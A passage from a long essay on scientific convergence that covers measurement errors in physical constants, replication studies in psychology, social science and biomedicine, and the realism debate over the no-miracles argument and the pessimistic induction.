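Shlyakhter graphed measurements of the neutron's lifetime (how long a free neutron lasts before it decays). As physicists repeated the measurement, their results got closer to the modern value, but the gap did not shrink relative to their stated errors, and many results were more than two error bars off. Shlyakhter found similar overconfidence in very different kinds of physical measurement, and considerably more in forecasts of population and energy use.

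The errors in measured constants have shrunk, often by a factor of a thousand or more, which is good evidence that the measured values are converging. But this record does not support using the latest stated error to judge how much convergence remains.

Shlyakhter's remedy is to widen every error bar by a default safety factor taken from the historical record. A commenter on Hanson's blog objected that only some groups underestimate their errors, and that if everyone inflates theirs, it becomes harder to see where the good results cluster. Hanson replied that physicists can see their own track record, so if they remain overconfident, they are choosing to. The international guide on measurement also rejects large arbitrary allowances for unknown errors. Isaac defends the guide and wants each source of error listed separately so that people can work on it. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy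 in measurement*, calls the choice a dilemma between safety and precision.

Both sides are probably right about different users. Someone who has to rely on a number should widen its error bar. An experimenter looking for a fault should keep the narrow one, because a 4-sigma gap leads people to recheck the apparatus, and a wider error bar would have hidden that gap.

*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) illustrates the first use. It reanalyses Millikan's data with a method that makes few assumptions about how errors behave, and even the resulting 68 percent range contains the modern value. The paper suggests that the narrow range held scientists back and that they would have reached the right charge sooner with the wider one. That seems doubtful, given how quickly the X-ray value appeared. The wider range also gave no clue that the viscosity value was wrong.

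### Constants nobody can test any more

Until 1983 physicists measured the speed of light in metres per second, using a metre defined separately. By then they knew the speed to about a metre per second, and they could measure the frequency of light so much better than before that they redefined the metre in terms of the speed of light (Cohen and Taylor, 1987, *Fundamental Physical Constants*). A metre is now the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Anyone who times light over a measured course and gets a different speed has therefore found an error in the length of the course.

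In 2019 the electron's charge was also fixed by definition, along with three other constants, including the Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The charge is now exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and no future experiment can show that number to be wrong. If the last measurements before 2019 were slightly off, the coulomb is a slightly different size from what physicists intended.

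The history tests above still work, because the exact value is far closer to the truth than Millikan's or Birge's. But for these constants the series of measured values has ended. The uncertainty has moved to other quantities, such as the strength of the magnetic force between two currents, which was exact by definition before 2019. Redefining units can't set the value of a constant that has no units, such as the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137 in any system. Bailey notes that its recommended values for 2006 and 2010 differed by 6.5 sigma because of a mistake in a long theoretical calculation.

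### The gravitational constant and the expansion of the universe

Physicists also still have to measure G, the constant in Newton's law of gravity, and they can only do so imprecisely. Gravity between objects small enough for a laboratory is extremely weak, and nobody can shield an experiment from the pull of other objects, such as passing lorries. Experimenters can move one of the masses back and forth in a regular rhythm and look only for a force with the same rhythm, which turns the outside pulls into random noise. Isaac describes an experiment that used this method to detect the attraction between two gold spheres about two millimetres across.

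The recommended value of the gravitational constant is 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, with a stated error of about one part in 45,000. The individual measurements agree much less well than this small error would imply. Bailey (2018) found that 35 percent of the differences between them exceed 2 sigma, 17 percent exceed 5 sigma, and one measurement disagrees by 65 sigma. Physicists at NIST have since repeated a measurement by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, using the bureau's own apparatus. A colleague added an offset to their data and kept it secret until they had finished the analysis, so they could not stop when the answer looked right. Their value was about 0.02 percent lower than the bureau's, a gap roughly nine times the bureau's stated error.

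A real variation in G could in principle cause such scatter, but this repeat makes that less likely, since two groups with much the same equipment got different answers. It is more likely that at least one experiment has an undetected fault. Little else in physics depends on the exact value of G, so engineering work such as radar measurement is unlikely to expose the error.

Cosmologists disagree about the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, and the disagreement could be significant. A value of 70 means that a galaxy recedes 70 km/s faster for every additional megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) of distance. Edwin Hubble's 1929 estimate was about 500. From the 1970s to the 1990s, one camp got about 50 and another about 100, each with a stated error of roughly 10 percent. In *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), the cosmologist James Peebles attributes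 the changes in the estimates over the years mainly to the discovery of systematic errors and partly to peer pressure.

Two methods of measuring how fast the universe is expanding currently disagree. In one, cosmologists fit their standard model of the universe to patterns in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now. In 2025 the South Pole Telescope team, combining its own data with those from other instruments, got 67.24 ± 0.35. The other method compares the speeds of galaxies with their distances, which are usually estimated from stars and exploding stars of known brightness. A large joint analysis of these measurements, also from 2025, got 73.50 ± 0.81. The results differ by 6.26, which is 7.1 sigma given their combined error of 0.88.

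If errors followed the bell curve, chance could not produce this discrepancy. An unsuspected fault could, judging by Bailey's data on fundamental constants, in which nearly 3 percent of the pairs of measurements were more than 10 sigma apart. The fault would more likely be in the galaxy distances, because several telescopes have given consistent measurements of the background radiation, and because each step in measuring distance relies on the one before. Also in 2025, Wendy Freedman's team in Chicago got about 70.4 ± 1.9 from nearby galaxies, which is compatible with both values. But the joint analysis combined several ways of measuring distance, and one fault would have to affect most of them in the same direction, as happened with Birge's four methods.

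If neither side has made a mistake, the standard model of cosmology is wrong somewhere. The lower figure for the Hubble constant is calculated by using the model to get from the early universe to today, so a missing ingredient in the model would make the figure wrong even if the telescopes were perfect. In the earlier dispute, the two sides differed by a factor of two, or about 4.5 sigma on their stated errors. The two sides now differ by only 9 percent, but the stated errors have shrunk so much that the disagreement has grown to 7 sigma.

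## Replication as a check on published findings

Physicists have measured the speed of light and the electron's charge so often that historians can see where the old values went wrong. But most published findings, such as that a drug helps patients or that a gene variant is associated with a disease, come from a single study that nobody repeats. Whether science as a whole is converging on the truth depends partly on what share of these findings are true and whether that share is growing.

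### How many positive findings should be true

Most such studies compare groups and calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant, or positive, when p is below 0.05. A false hypothesis therefore has a 5 percent chance of a positive result. For a true hypothesis, the chance of a positive result is the study's power, which grows with the number of participants and the size of the effect.

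The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these chances. Let R be the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for every false one, let α be the significance threshold, and let β be the chance of missing a real effect, so that power is 1 − β. For every false hypothesis, a field then gets α false positives and (1 − β)R true ones on average. The share of positive findings that are true is

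(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses and 200 of them are true, so R is 1/4. Power of 36 percent is realistic, since *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* cites a survey of nearly 8,000 psychology papers that put the median slightly higher. The studies will detect 72 of the true hypotheses and give positive results for 40 of the 800 false ones, so 72 of the 112 positive findings, or 64 percent, are true.

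| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | Threshold | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 0.05 | 72 | 40 | 64% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.05 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.05 | 18 | 47.5 | 27% |
| 200 | 11% | 0.005 | 23 | 4 | 85% |

The last row describes the same studies as the first but with a stricter threshold, which lowers their power. At 36 percent power and the usual threshold, most positive findings are true only if more than about one in eight of the tested hypotheses are true.

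Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 percent power, researchers would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants unrelated to the disease, so a positive result would have roughly a 0.12 percent chance of being true.

His title makes a stronger claim than this formula can support alone, because nobody knows R for most fields. He also added a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have been negative but are published as positive. If that share is 10 percent, the 64 percent in the psychology example drops to 42. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that his argument was partly circular. They said his model discounts the evidence from every study so heavily that even a pooled analysis of many trials can provide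 only modest support. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his estimates of the share of positive findings that are true ran from 0.1 to 85 percent, depending on the type of study, and that even without bias the share is probably below half outside large randomized trials. That conclusion also depends on a guess about R. Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek started from published p-values instead and estimated in 2014 that only about 14 percent of positive findings in leading medical journals were false, though they used only the p-values that appear in abstracts.

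### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the first replication project to become widely known, which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the replications found effects about half as large as the originals. Other definitions of success gave rates of up to 68 percent, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*.

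SCORE, a much broader programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, involved 865 researchers and published its results in April 2026. For the replication part, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) drew papers at random from 54 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, all published between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported.

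Of the 164 papers, 49 percent replicated by the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Thirteen ways of defining success gave rates from 29 to 75 percent. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to lie inside the replication's margin of error, a test that a real effect can easily fail if the original study exaggerated it. Among fields, education had the highest replication rate, at 63 percent, and economics the lowest, at 42.5 percent, but with only 13 education papers and 24 economics papers, the gap could easily be chance.

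The teams started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, mostly ones that were feasible to repeat on their budget. The completed replications were therefore not a fully random sample.

The programme also checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the original data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. When researchers reran the original analysis on 143 papers, they reproduced the published result exactly in 54 percent of cases and approximately in 74 percent. Other teams gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods, and 74 percent of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion.

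*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports the newest large project, which concerns laboratory biology. The project selected experiments that Brazilian scientists published between 1998 and 2017 using three common methods: a chemical test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The coordinators sent each laboratory a protocol without identifying the original paper or its result. Fifty-six laboratories ran 143 replications, and a committee that could not see the results judged 90 of them, covering 45 experiments, to be valid.

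| Project | Findings repeated | Significant in the same direction | Range across definitions of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 36–68% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers in six social sciences | 49% | 29–75% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 45 laboratory experiments | 20% | 20–44% |

The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80 percent in the original Brazilian papers and 8 percent in the replications. But the replications were much noisier than the originals, so many had less power than planned. Even among the 35 experiments with enough power, only 26 percent were significant in the same direction. The replicating laboratories also deviated from the registered protocol in 95 percent of cases.

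### Why a replication rate is not a truth rate

The 49 percent replication rate would nearly equal the share of social science findings that are true if every true effect had its published size. True findings would then replicate almost always, and false ones 2.5 percent of the time, since half of all chance positives point the wrong way. Under those conditions, 48 percent of the findings would be true.

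Published effects are usually too large. A study with 36 percent power can reach significance only if chance makes the effect look at least 22 percent bigger than it is, and the significant results from such studies overstate the effect by about 65 percent on average. Replicators who choose their sample size based on the published effect therefore have less power than they think. If the true effects in the SCORE papers were 40 percent of the published ones, which is the ratio of the two medians, the typical replication would have had a 45 percent chance of success instead of 99.6 percent. So a replication rate close to 49 percent is roughly what we would expect if half the findings were true and correctly measured, or if all of them were true but badly exaggerated.

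In 9.7 percent of the papers in the SCORE results, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Even if every original finding were false, chance would produce such reversals in only about 2.5 percent. Some of these effects may really differ between places and times, or small distortions in the data may have produced significant results in opposite directions in the original study and the replication.

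People who defend a finding that failed to replicate often appeal to changed conditions, and sometimes they are right. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that showed people something about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered. But researchers who tested this defence directly have found little support for it. In the 2018 project Many Labs 2, Richard Klein and colleagues ran replications of 28 psychological findings, each on dozens of samples from around the world. About half held up, and those that failed mostly failed everywhere.

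A false finding can also replicate reliably if the studies share a flaw, as happened when Birge's six investigators agreed on a speed of light that was too low. In a more serious case from medicine, for years studies found that women who took hormones after menopause had much less heart disease than women who didn't, often by a third or more. Then the Women's Health Initiative assigned 16,608 women at random to hormones or a placebo, and reported in 2002 that heart disease was 29 percent more common in the hormone group. Women who chose to take hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with, and each new comparison repeated that difference. Later analyses suggest that hormones may be less harmful to the heart in women who start soon after menopause, which probably explains part of the gap between the earlier studies and the trial.

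Such reversals are common among the practices that doctors have tested. For *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Researchers are more likely to run a trial on a practice they already doubt, so the reversal rate for all of medicine is probably lower. Still, many doctors had adopted the reversed treatments based on earlier evidence, and it took better trials to expose the mistake.

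### Whether reliability is rising

A low replication rate would not count against convergence if the rate were rising, but there is little evidence on whether it is. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change with year of publication between 2009 and 2018, but they had only 164 papers and could easily have missed a rise of ten percentage points.

Paul Bogdan's *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025) used a much larger sample but a less direct measure. He extracted the p-values from 240,355 psychology papers published between 2004 and 2024 and calculated the share of significant ones that were "fragile", meaning between 0.01 and 0.05. Such results replicate less often. In an analysis of 103 replications by Michael Gordon and colleagues, 74 percent of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, against 28 percent of those with higher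 p-values. The fragile share fell in every branch of psychology. Overall, it fell from 32 percent before 2012 to about 26 percent in 2024, the share Bogdan's simulations predict for studies with 80 percent power.

*Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, disputes the 26 percent benchmark. In its simulation of 10,000 experiments with 80 percent power, 27 percent of the significant p-values were in the fragile range, close to Bogdan's figure. But this assumes researchers guess the size of each effect correctly when they choose their samples. Letting the true effects vary around the guess lowered the fragile share to 16 percent, making half of the hypotheses false raised it to 29 percent, and doing both gave 20 percent. A change from 32 to 26 percent could therefore reflect a shift in which effects psychologists study, not in how carefully they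 study them.

Bogdan's count also includes every p-value in a results section, not just those for the paper's main claim. If the typical test had 36 percent power and the effect were real, more than half of the significant results would be fragile, but even in 2004 the share was far lower. Many of the p-values presumably come from tests of effects that nobody doubted.

Sample sizes are better evidence, because they are hard to misread. Bogdan's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that the median study in social psychology had 80 to 100 participants for most of the decade to 2014 and now has about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50 to 100 percent larger than ten years ago. Larger samples raise power, which, by the formula above, raises the share of positive findings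 that are true, provided psychologists haven't also moved on to smaller effects or less likely hypotheses. Journals have also become stricter about sharing data and code. But nobody has yet repeated the studies in a large random sample of papers from the 2020s, which would be the direct test.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the expense of replication by training a computer model to predict from a paper's text whether it would replicate. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, applied such a model to more than 14,000 papers spanning two decades. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* then reported duplicate papers in the training data and predictions that followed writing style, which has no bearing on whether a finding is true. The three automated methods that SCORE tried were not consistently good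 at predicting replication either, whereas groups of people were right more than three quarters of the time.

People can often tell which findings will fail to replicate, but they mostly keep citing them. Wu and colleagues found no relation between a paper's citations and its estimated replicability. In 2022 the sociologist Paul von Hippel examined 98 of the papers that the 2015 psychology project had tested. After a failed replication, citations fell by only 5 to 9 percent relative to papers that had passed, a drop that was not distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3 percent of the later articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

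### Unreliable papers and reliable textbooks

Many scientists are not much troubled by this. They regard a journal article as a progress report, and think textbooks contain the small part of published work that other researchers have tested, used and built on. On this view, textbooks could be almost entirely correct even if half of all papers were wrong.

Replication can raise the share of positive findings that are true. In the psychology example, 72 of the 112 positive findings were true. Suppose other researchers repeat all 112 in studies with 90 percent power and keep only those that come out significant in the same direction. About 65 of the true findings will survive, along with one of the 40 false ones, so 98 percent of what remains is true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies. If one hypothesis in eleven is true and ten studies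 with 80 percent power test each one, a hypothesis with at least one positive study has a 20 percent chance of being true, while one with at least three has a 90 percent chance. They add that the calculation holds only without bias. If researchers leave negative results unpublished, readers cannot tell three positive studies out of ten from three out of three.

Replication has filtered out unreliable findings in genetics, and reliability there has also risen. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently. Geneticists responded by requiring a p-value below 0.00000005 and recruiting enormous samples. Under that threshold, Ioannidis's schizophrenia search would give about 0.005 false positives instead of 5,000, and if the samples were large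 enough to keep power at 60 percent, 99.9 percent of its findings would be true. In 2022 an international consortium reported 287 regions of the genome linked to schizophrenia, after comparing about 77,000 people who had the disease with a larger group who did not. Results that pass the stricter threshold usually recur in new samples.

Evidence about whole bodies of accepted knowledge is harder to find. Biologists who study immunity in fruit flies checked the main claims of 400 papers in their field, published between 1959 and 2011, against later work. They found that 61 percent of the claims had been verified and 7 percent challenged, while most of the others had never been retested. This looks far better than the results from Brazil, but the standard was different. A claim passed if other published work supported it, even if the methods differed, and journals publish confirmations more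 readily than failures.

The filter is also less reliable when the studies are not independent, because they can share a flaw. Many consistent studies supported the advice on hormones and heart disease, so it would have passed any test that counted positive results. A different kind of study, which could not share their flaw, exposed the error. No replication project has yet drawn its sample from textbooks, so the claim that textbooks are mostly right depends on this sort of reasoning and on examples.

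Replication also only tests whether an effect exists. Tyner and colleagues point out that an effect can recur even when researchers have misinterpreted it. Le Verrier, for example, correctly found an extra drift in Mercury's orbit but wrongly attributed it to an undiscovered planet.

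## Predictive success and the record of abandoned theories

Scientists who believe in hidden causes, such as electrons or curved spacetime, usually defend the belief by pointing to how well theories about them predict. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, correctly predicts the electron's magnetic strength to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to see how that could happen if there were no electrons.

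The philosopher J. J. C. Smart turned this thought into an argument in 1963, writing that realists have no need to believe in a "cosmic coincidence". Hilary Putnam gave it its best-known wording in 1975, when he wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Philosophers now call it the no-miracles argument. Laudan sets it out in steps, roughly like this:

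1. If a theory is approximately true and its terms refer, it will usually be successful.
2. The theories of science are successful.
3. So they are probably approximately true, and their terms probably refer.

The argument from a theory's predictive success to its truth is an inference to the best explanation, not a valid deduction. Rain makes streets wet, but a street may also be wet because a cleaning lorry has gone past. The argument's strength therefore depends on how bad the other explanations are, and Putnam thought the only other one was a miracle.

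It also depends on what counts as success. A theory adjusted until it fits the data will fit whether or not it is true, as Bob's and Alice's laws both fitted Mercury's drift. Realists therefore give most weight to novel predictions, which are predictions of something not used to build the theory.

### Fresnel's bright spot

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French Academy competition on diffraction, the bending of light around obstacles. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, preferred the rival theory that light is a stream of particles. He worked out from Fresnel's theory that the exact centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc weren't there, which seemed absurd.

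The centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's rim, so waves coming round the edge from all sides arrive there in step and reinforce one another. The spot must be tiny, because with a disc 2 mm across, a screen a metre away and green light, waves from opposite sides of the rim are half a wavelength out of step about an eighth of a millimetre off centre.

François Arago, another of the judges, stuck a 2 mm metal disc to a glass plate with wax, shone light at it and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize. The astronomer Joseph-Nicolas Delisle had seen such a spot a century earlier, but people had forgotten his report. Since Fresnel had not used that report, the prediction still counts as novel.

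This prediction is close to an ideal case for a realist. Nobody would expect a bright spot if light were a stream of particles travelling in straight lines, and it would be strange luck if a theory with nothing right in it had led Poisson to predict one. But Fresnel's theory treated light as waves in an ether, and there is no ether. Laudan cites the spot as evidence against realism, adding, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" He also recalls that Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

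The spot is good evidence that Fresnel was right about something, but physicists in 1820 who took it as evidence for everything he believed about light would have been wrong. Most realists now answer that a success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it, a position called selective realism.

### Growing success and growing truthlikeness

William Newton-Smith's *The Rationality of Science* (1981) gives the version of the argument that bears most directly on convergence. He conceded that the historical evidence supports expecting any theory, including his own favourites, to be found false within about 200 years. But he took it as undeniable that newer theories predict better than older ones. If a more truthlike theory is likely to be more successful, then growing truthlikeness would explain the growing success, which he thought would otherwise be "totally mystifying".

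This fits the planetary tables well, since their errors shrank by a factor of more than ten million. The difficulty is the assumption that truthlikeness brings success. Newton-Smith described successive theories as gaining truth content without gaining falsity content. If those contents are Popper's sets of true and false consequences, Tichý and Miller proved that a false theory can't improve on another false theory in this way, and Newton-Smith expected all the theories to be false.

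Newton-Smith admitted that nobody had a satisfactory analysis of truthlikeness, but replied that scientists have used many concepts fruitfully before anyone analysed them. Laudan objected that the concept must at least be clear enough to show whether truthlike theories would predict well. If an approximately true theory is one with more true consequences than false ones, all the consequences tested so far could still be false. Defining approximate truth by the number of mistakes has the same problem. A weather forecast can be right about heat and rain but wrong about wind, and wind may be the only thing anybody checked.

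Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, gives an example from physics in which making a theory truer makes its predictions worse. In the nineteenth century physicists found that metals which conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. If you divide a metal's heat conductivity by its electrical conductivity and then by the temperature, you get nearly the same number for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls that bounce off fixed ions. His theory gives the number as

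L = mv²c / (3ne²T)

where m is the electron's mass, e its charge and v its typical speed, n is the number of electrons in a given volume, c is the heat needed to warm them by one degree, and T is the temperature. From the physics of gases Drude took mv² to be 3kT and c to be 3nk/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. Almost everything cancels, leaving L = 3k²/2e², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

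That is within a factor of about two, and Drude had used no facts about conduction to get it, so it was a novel prediction. He also made an error that doubled his figure to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which seemed to match the measurement even better. But electrons in metals obey quantum rules, which Arnold Sommerfeld applied to them in 1928. At room temperature, v² is actually about 100 times Drude's value, and c is roughly a hundredth of his.

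| Electron speed | Heat capacity | Predicted value of L |
|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | roughly 100 times too high |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | roughly 100 times too low |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |

Correcting just one of Drude's errors would have made his theory truer but its prediction far worse, so his case is a clearer example than Copernicus's latitudes.

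Pizzochero calls Drude's success a coincidence, which seems a little strong. Drude assumed that all the electrons carry heat at modest speeds, when a small fraction of them carry it at high speeds. The smaller the fraction, the higher the speed, so his errors about number and speed come from one mistake and cancel in every metal and at every temperature. He was also right that the same particles carry both heat and charge. His theory did fail elsewhere, since metals take up far less heat than it predicts.

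Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the fine splitting of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum is a harder case for realists. He derived it by assuming that the electron travels in elliptical orbits. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory gives the same formula, though it contains no such orbits and relies on the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld knew nothing about. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement perhaps "the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". The usual explanation is that the errors from leaving out spin and from leaving out the electron's wave nature happen to cancel for hydrogen.

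A realist can compare such cases to a student who gets a high mark by cheating, but most high marks still come from knowing the subject. Pizzochero thinks this answer is too easy. It is fair if lucky successes are rare, but someone has to show that they are.

### Van Fraassen's rival explanation

Bas van Fraassen denied that success needs a realist explanation. He wrote in 1980 that theories are born into "a jungle red in tooth and claw". Scientists discard the ones that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones we have are successful, just as living species are unsurprisingly fairly good at surviving.

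Jarrett Leplin replied that selection explains how we come to have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. In the same way, the rules of a tennis tournament explain why the finalists are good players but not what makes either of them good. Fresnel's theory is an example, because no one had selected it for making correct predictions about discs when Poisson calculated that it predicted the bright spot.

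Van Fraassen thinks the surviving theories are the ones that captured real regularities in nature. On his view, if Fresnel's equations captured the regularities in how light spreads, they would hold for discs too. He sees no need to ask why the equations captured them. A realist does ask, and answers that light has something of the nature Fresnel gave it. Norton (2026) adds in *Small-r realism* that competition among theories may favour truth. If being right about what underlies the regularities makes a theory more likely to survive, the survivors will tend to be right about it, and van Fraassen gives no argument to exclude this.

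Selection matters more when there are many candidate theories. Some false ones will then pass their tests by luck, as some of the psychologists' false hypotheses did, and textbook readers will never hear of the ones that failed.

### The pessimistic induction

The opposing argument from history took shape in the "bankruptcy of science" dispute that Tolstoy joined in 1893. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière asked in 1889 whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter that Descartes thought carried the planets. In 1895, after a visit to the Vatican, Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt.

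Charles Richet answered with his own induction from past successes. In 1823 two chemists wrote that they were almost certain nobody would ever find the colouring matter of the blood, but forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin. Both sides turned out to be partly right about the science of their own day, since physicists dropped the ether but biologists still accept natural selection.

Putnam, who had introduced the talk of miracles, also saw that this history threatened realism. If no term in the science of more than fifty years ago referred, then probably no term in today's science refers either. He called this induction "disastrous". Partly to block it, realists adopted the theory of reference that he and Kripke developed.

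Mary Hesse proposed another version in 1976. Her "principle of no privilege" holds that our own theories are as liable to radical change as past ones were. She argued that past and present theories conflict about what the world is made of, so they can't all be true, and since none is privileged, they must all be false. The last step depends entirely on the principle, because one of the conflicting theories could still be true. Hesse inferred the principle from the historical record, so her argument is no stronger than that induction.

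Most people now discuss Laudan's version. His 1981 paper lists twelve theories that he says were once successful and well confirmed, although their central terms did not refer to anything.

| Theory | What its supporters believed |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Transparent spheres carry the planets round |
| Humoral medicine | Illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Rubbed objects give off a fine substance that pulls on light things |
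| Catastrophist geology | A worldwide flood shaped the rocks |
| Phlogiston | Burning things give off a substance |
| Caloric | Heat is a weightless fluid |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat is a vibration, in some versions of an ether |
| Vital force | Living things run on a force that dead matter lacks |
| Electromagnetic ether | Electric and magnetic effects travel through a medium filling space |
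| Optical ether | Light is a wave in such a medium |
| Circular inertia | A body left to itself keeps moving in a circle |
| Spontaneous generation | Living things arise from non-living matter |

He then guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He gave no count to support this famous six-to-one ratio.

The theories on the list vary greatly in how successful they were. The optical ether is associated with the prediction of the bright spot, but it is hard to think of a comparable success for humoral medicine. A realist who counts only novel predictions can dismiss several entries, but not all of them. Later critics, notably Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers, also compiled lists of abandoned theories with stronger successes, including Niels Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium.

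Laudan also argues that theories can be right about what exists and still fail. Most chemists gave up on atoms in the eighteenth century because atomic theories explained so little, and Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move did badly for about thirty years. Meanwhile, he says, geologists did successful work based on the false basic assumption that the continents were fixed.

### An induction, or a broken link

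Many philosophers read Laudan's list of past theories as a sample. They reason that because six out of seven successful past theories were false, about 86 percent of successful present ones probably are too. Norton notes that Laudan's 1981 paper never calls its argument an induction, though Vecsey (2024), in *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?*, finds an inductive argument in Laudan's earlier book, *Progress and Its Problems* (1977).

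The paper concludes that a theory's success does not justify thinking that its central terms refer. On this reading, which Stathis Psillos developed, the argument starts by granting the realist's assumption that success is a sign of truth. If so, our successful theories are roughly true, and past theories that contradict them were false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a sign of truth. The argument removes the support that success seemed to give present theories, but it does not show that they are false.

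Few realists claim that every successful theory is true, since a single counterexample would refute that claim. They mean that successful theories are generally true, just as birds generally fly although kiwis don't. Exceptions matter to this claim only if they are common enough, so a critic who reads the argument this way needs to show how often successful theories are false.

### What the list leaves out

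The frequencies that matter are not the ones on the list, as Peter Lewis (2001) showed in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with numbers. Suppose 1 theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed only 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 theories:

| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 0 |
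| False | 49 | 931 |

Only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true, so a historian looking through them would find that most were false. Success is still an excellent test here, because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 0.02 to about 0.29. Most successful theories are false only because nearly all theories are false. Ioannidis used the same arithmetic to show how a field that tests mostly improbable hypotheses produces mostly false findings.

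Even if Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to one successful true theory were correct, it would not show that success is a poor test of truth. The ratio would be six to one if false theories succeed at the same 5 percent rate and 1 theory in 121 is true. It would also be six to one if half of all false theories succeed and 1 theory in 13 is true, and then success is a very poor test. A historian would need to know how many false theories failed to tell these cases apart, and Laudan's list contains only successes.

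In *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, Juha Saatsi (2005) rejected the charge that the pessimistic induction is fallacious. He argued that critics had lost sight of the argument's purpose and that realists must still attack one of its premises. He has a point if the purpose was to remove a reason for belief. The 5 percent in the example is assumed, and realists have not measured it, just as Laudan did not measure his ratio.

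The same arithmetic weakens the no-miracles argument. Colin Howson called the argument "thoroughly fallacious" in 2000 because it neglects the base rate, the share of all theories that are true. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare it to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is ill, and the test catches every case but also flags 5 percent of healthy people. Of every 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who concludes that a patient who tests positive is probably ill because the test is rarely wrong makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that a successful theory is probably true because false theories rarely succeed.

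Doctors can find the base rate of a disease because people who have it eventually develop symptoms, but a true theory never shows any further sign that it is true. Magnus and Callender conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. If we could find out what share of our theories is true, we would not need the no-miracles argument. If we can't, the argument has to assume that the share is large, which is what the antirealist disputes. They make the same objection to the pessimistic induction, and suggest debating instead whether particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, exist, based on the evidence for each.

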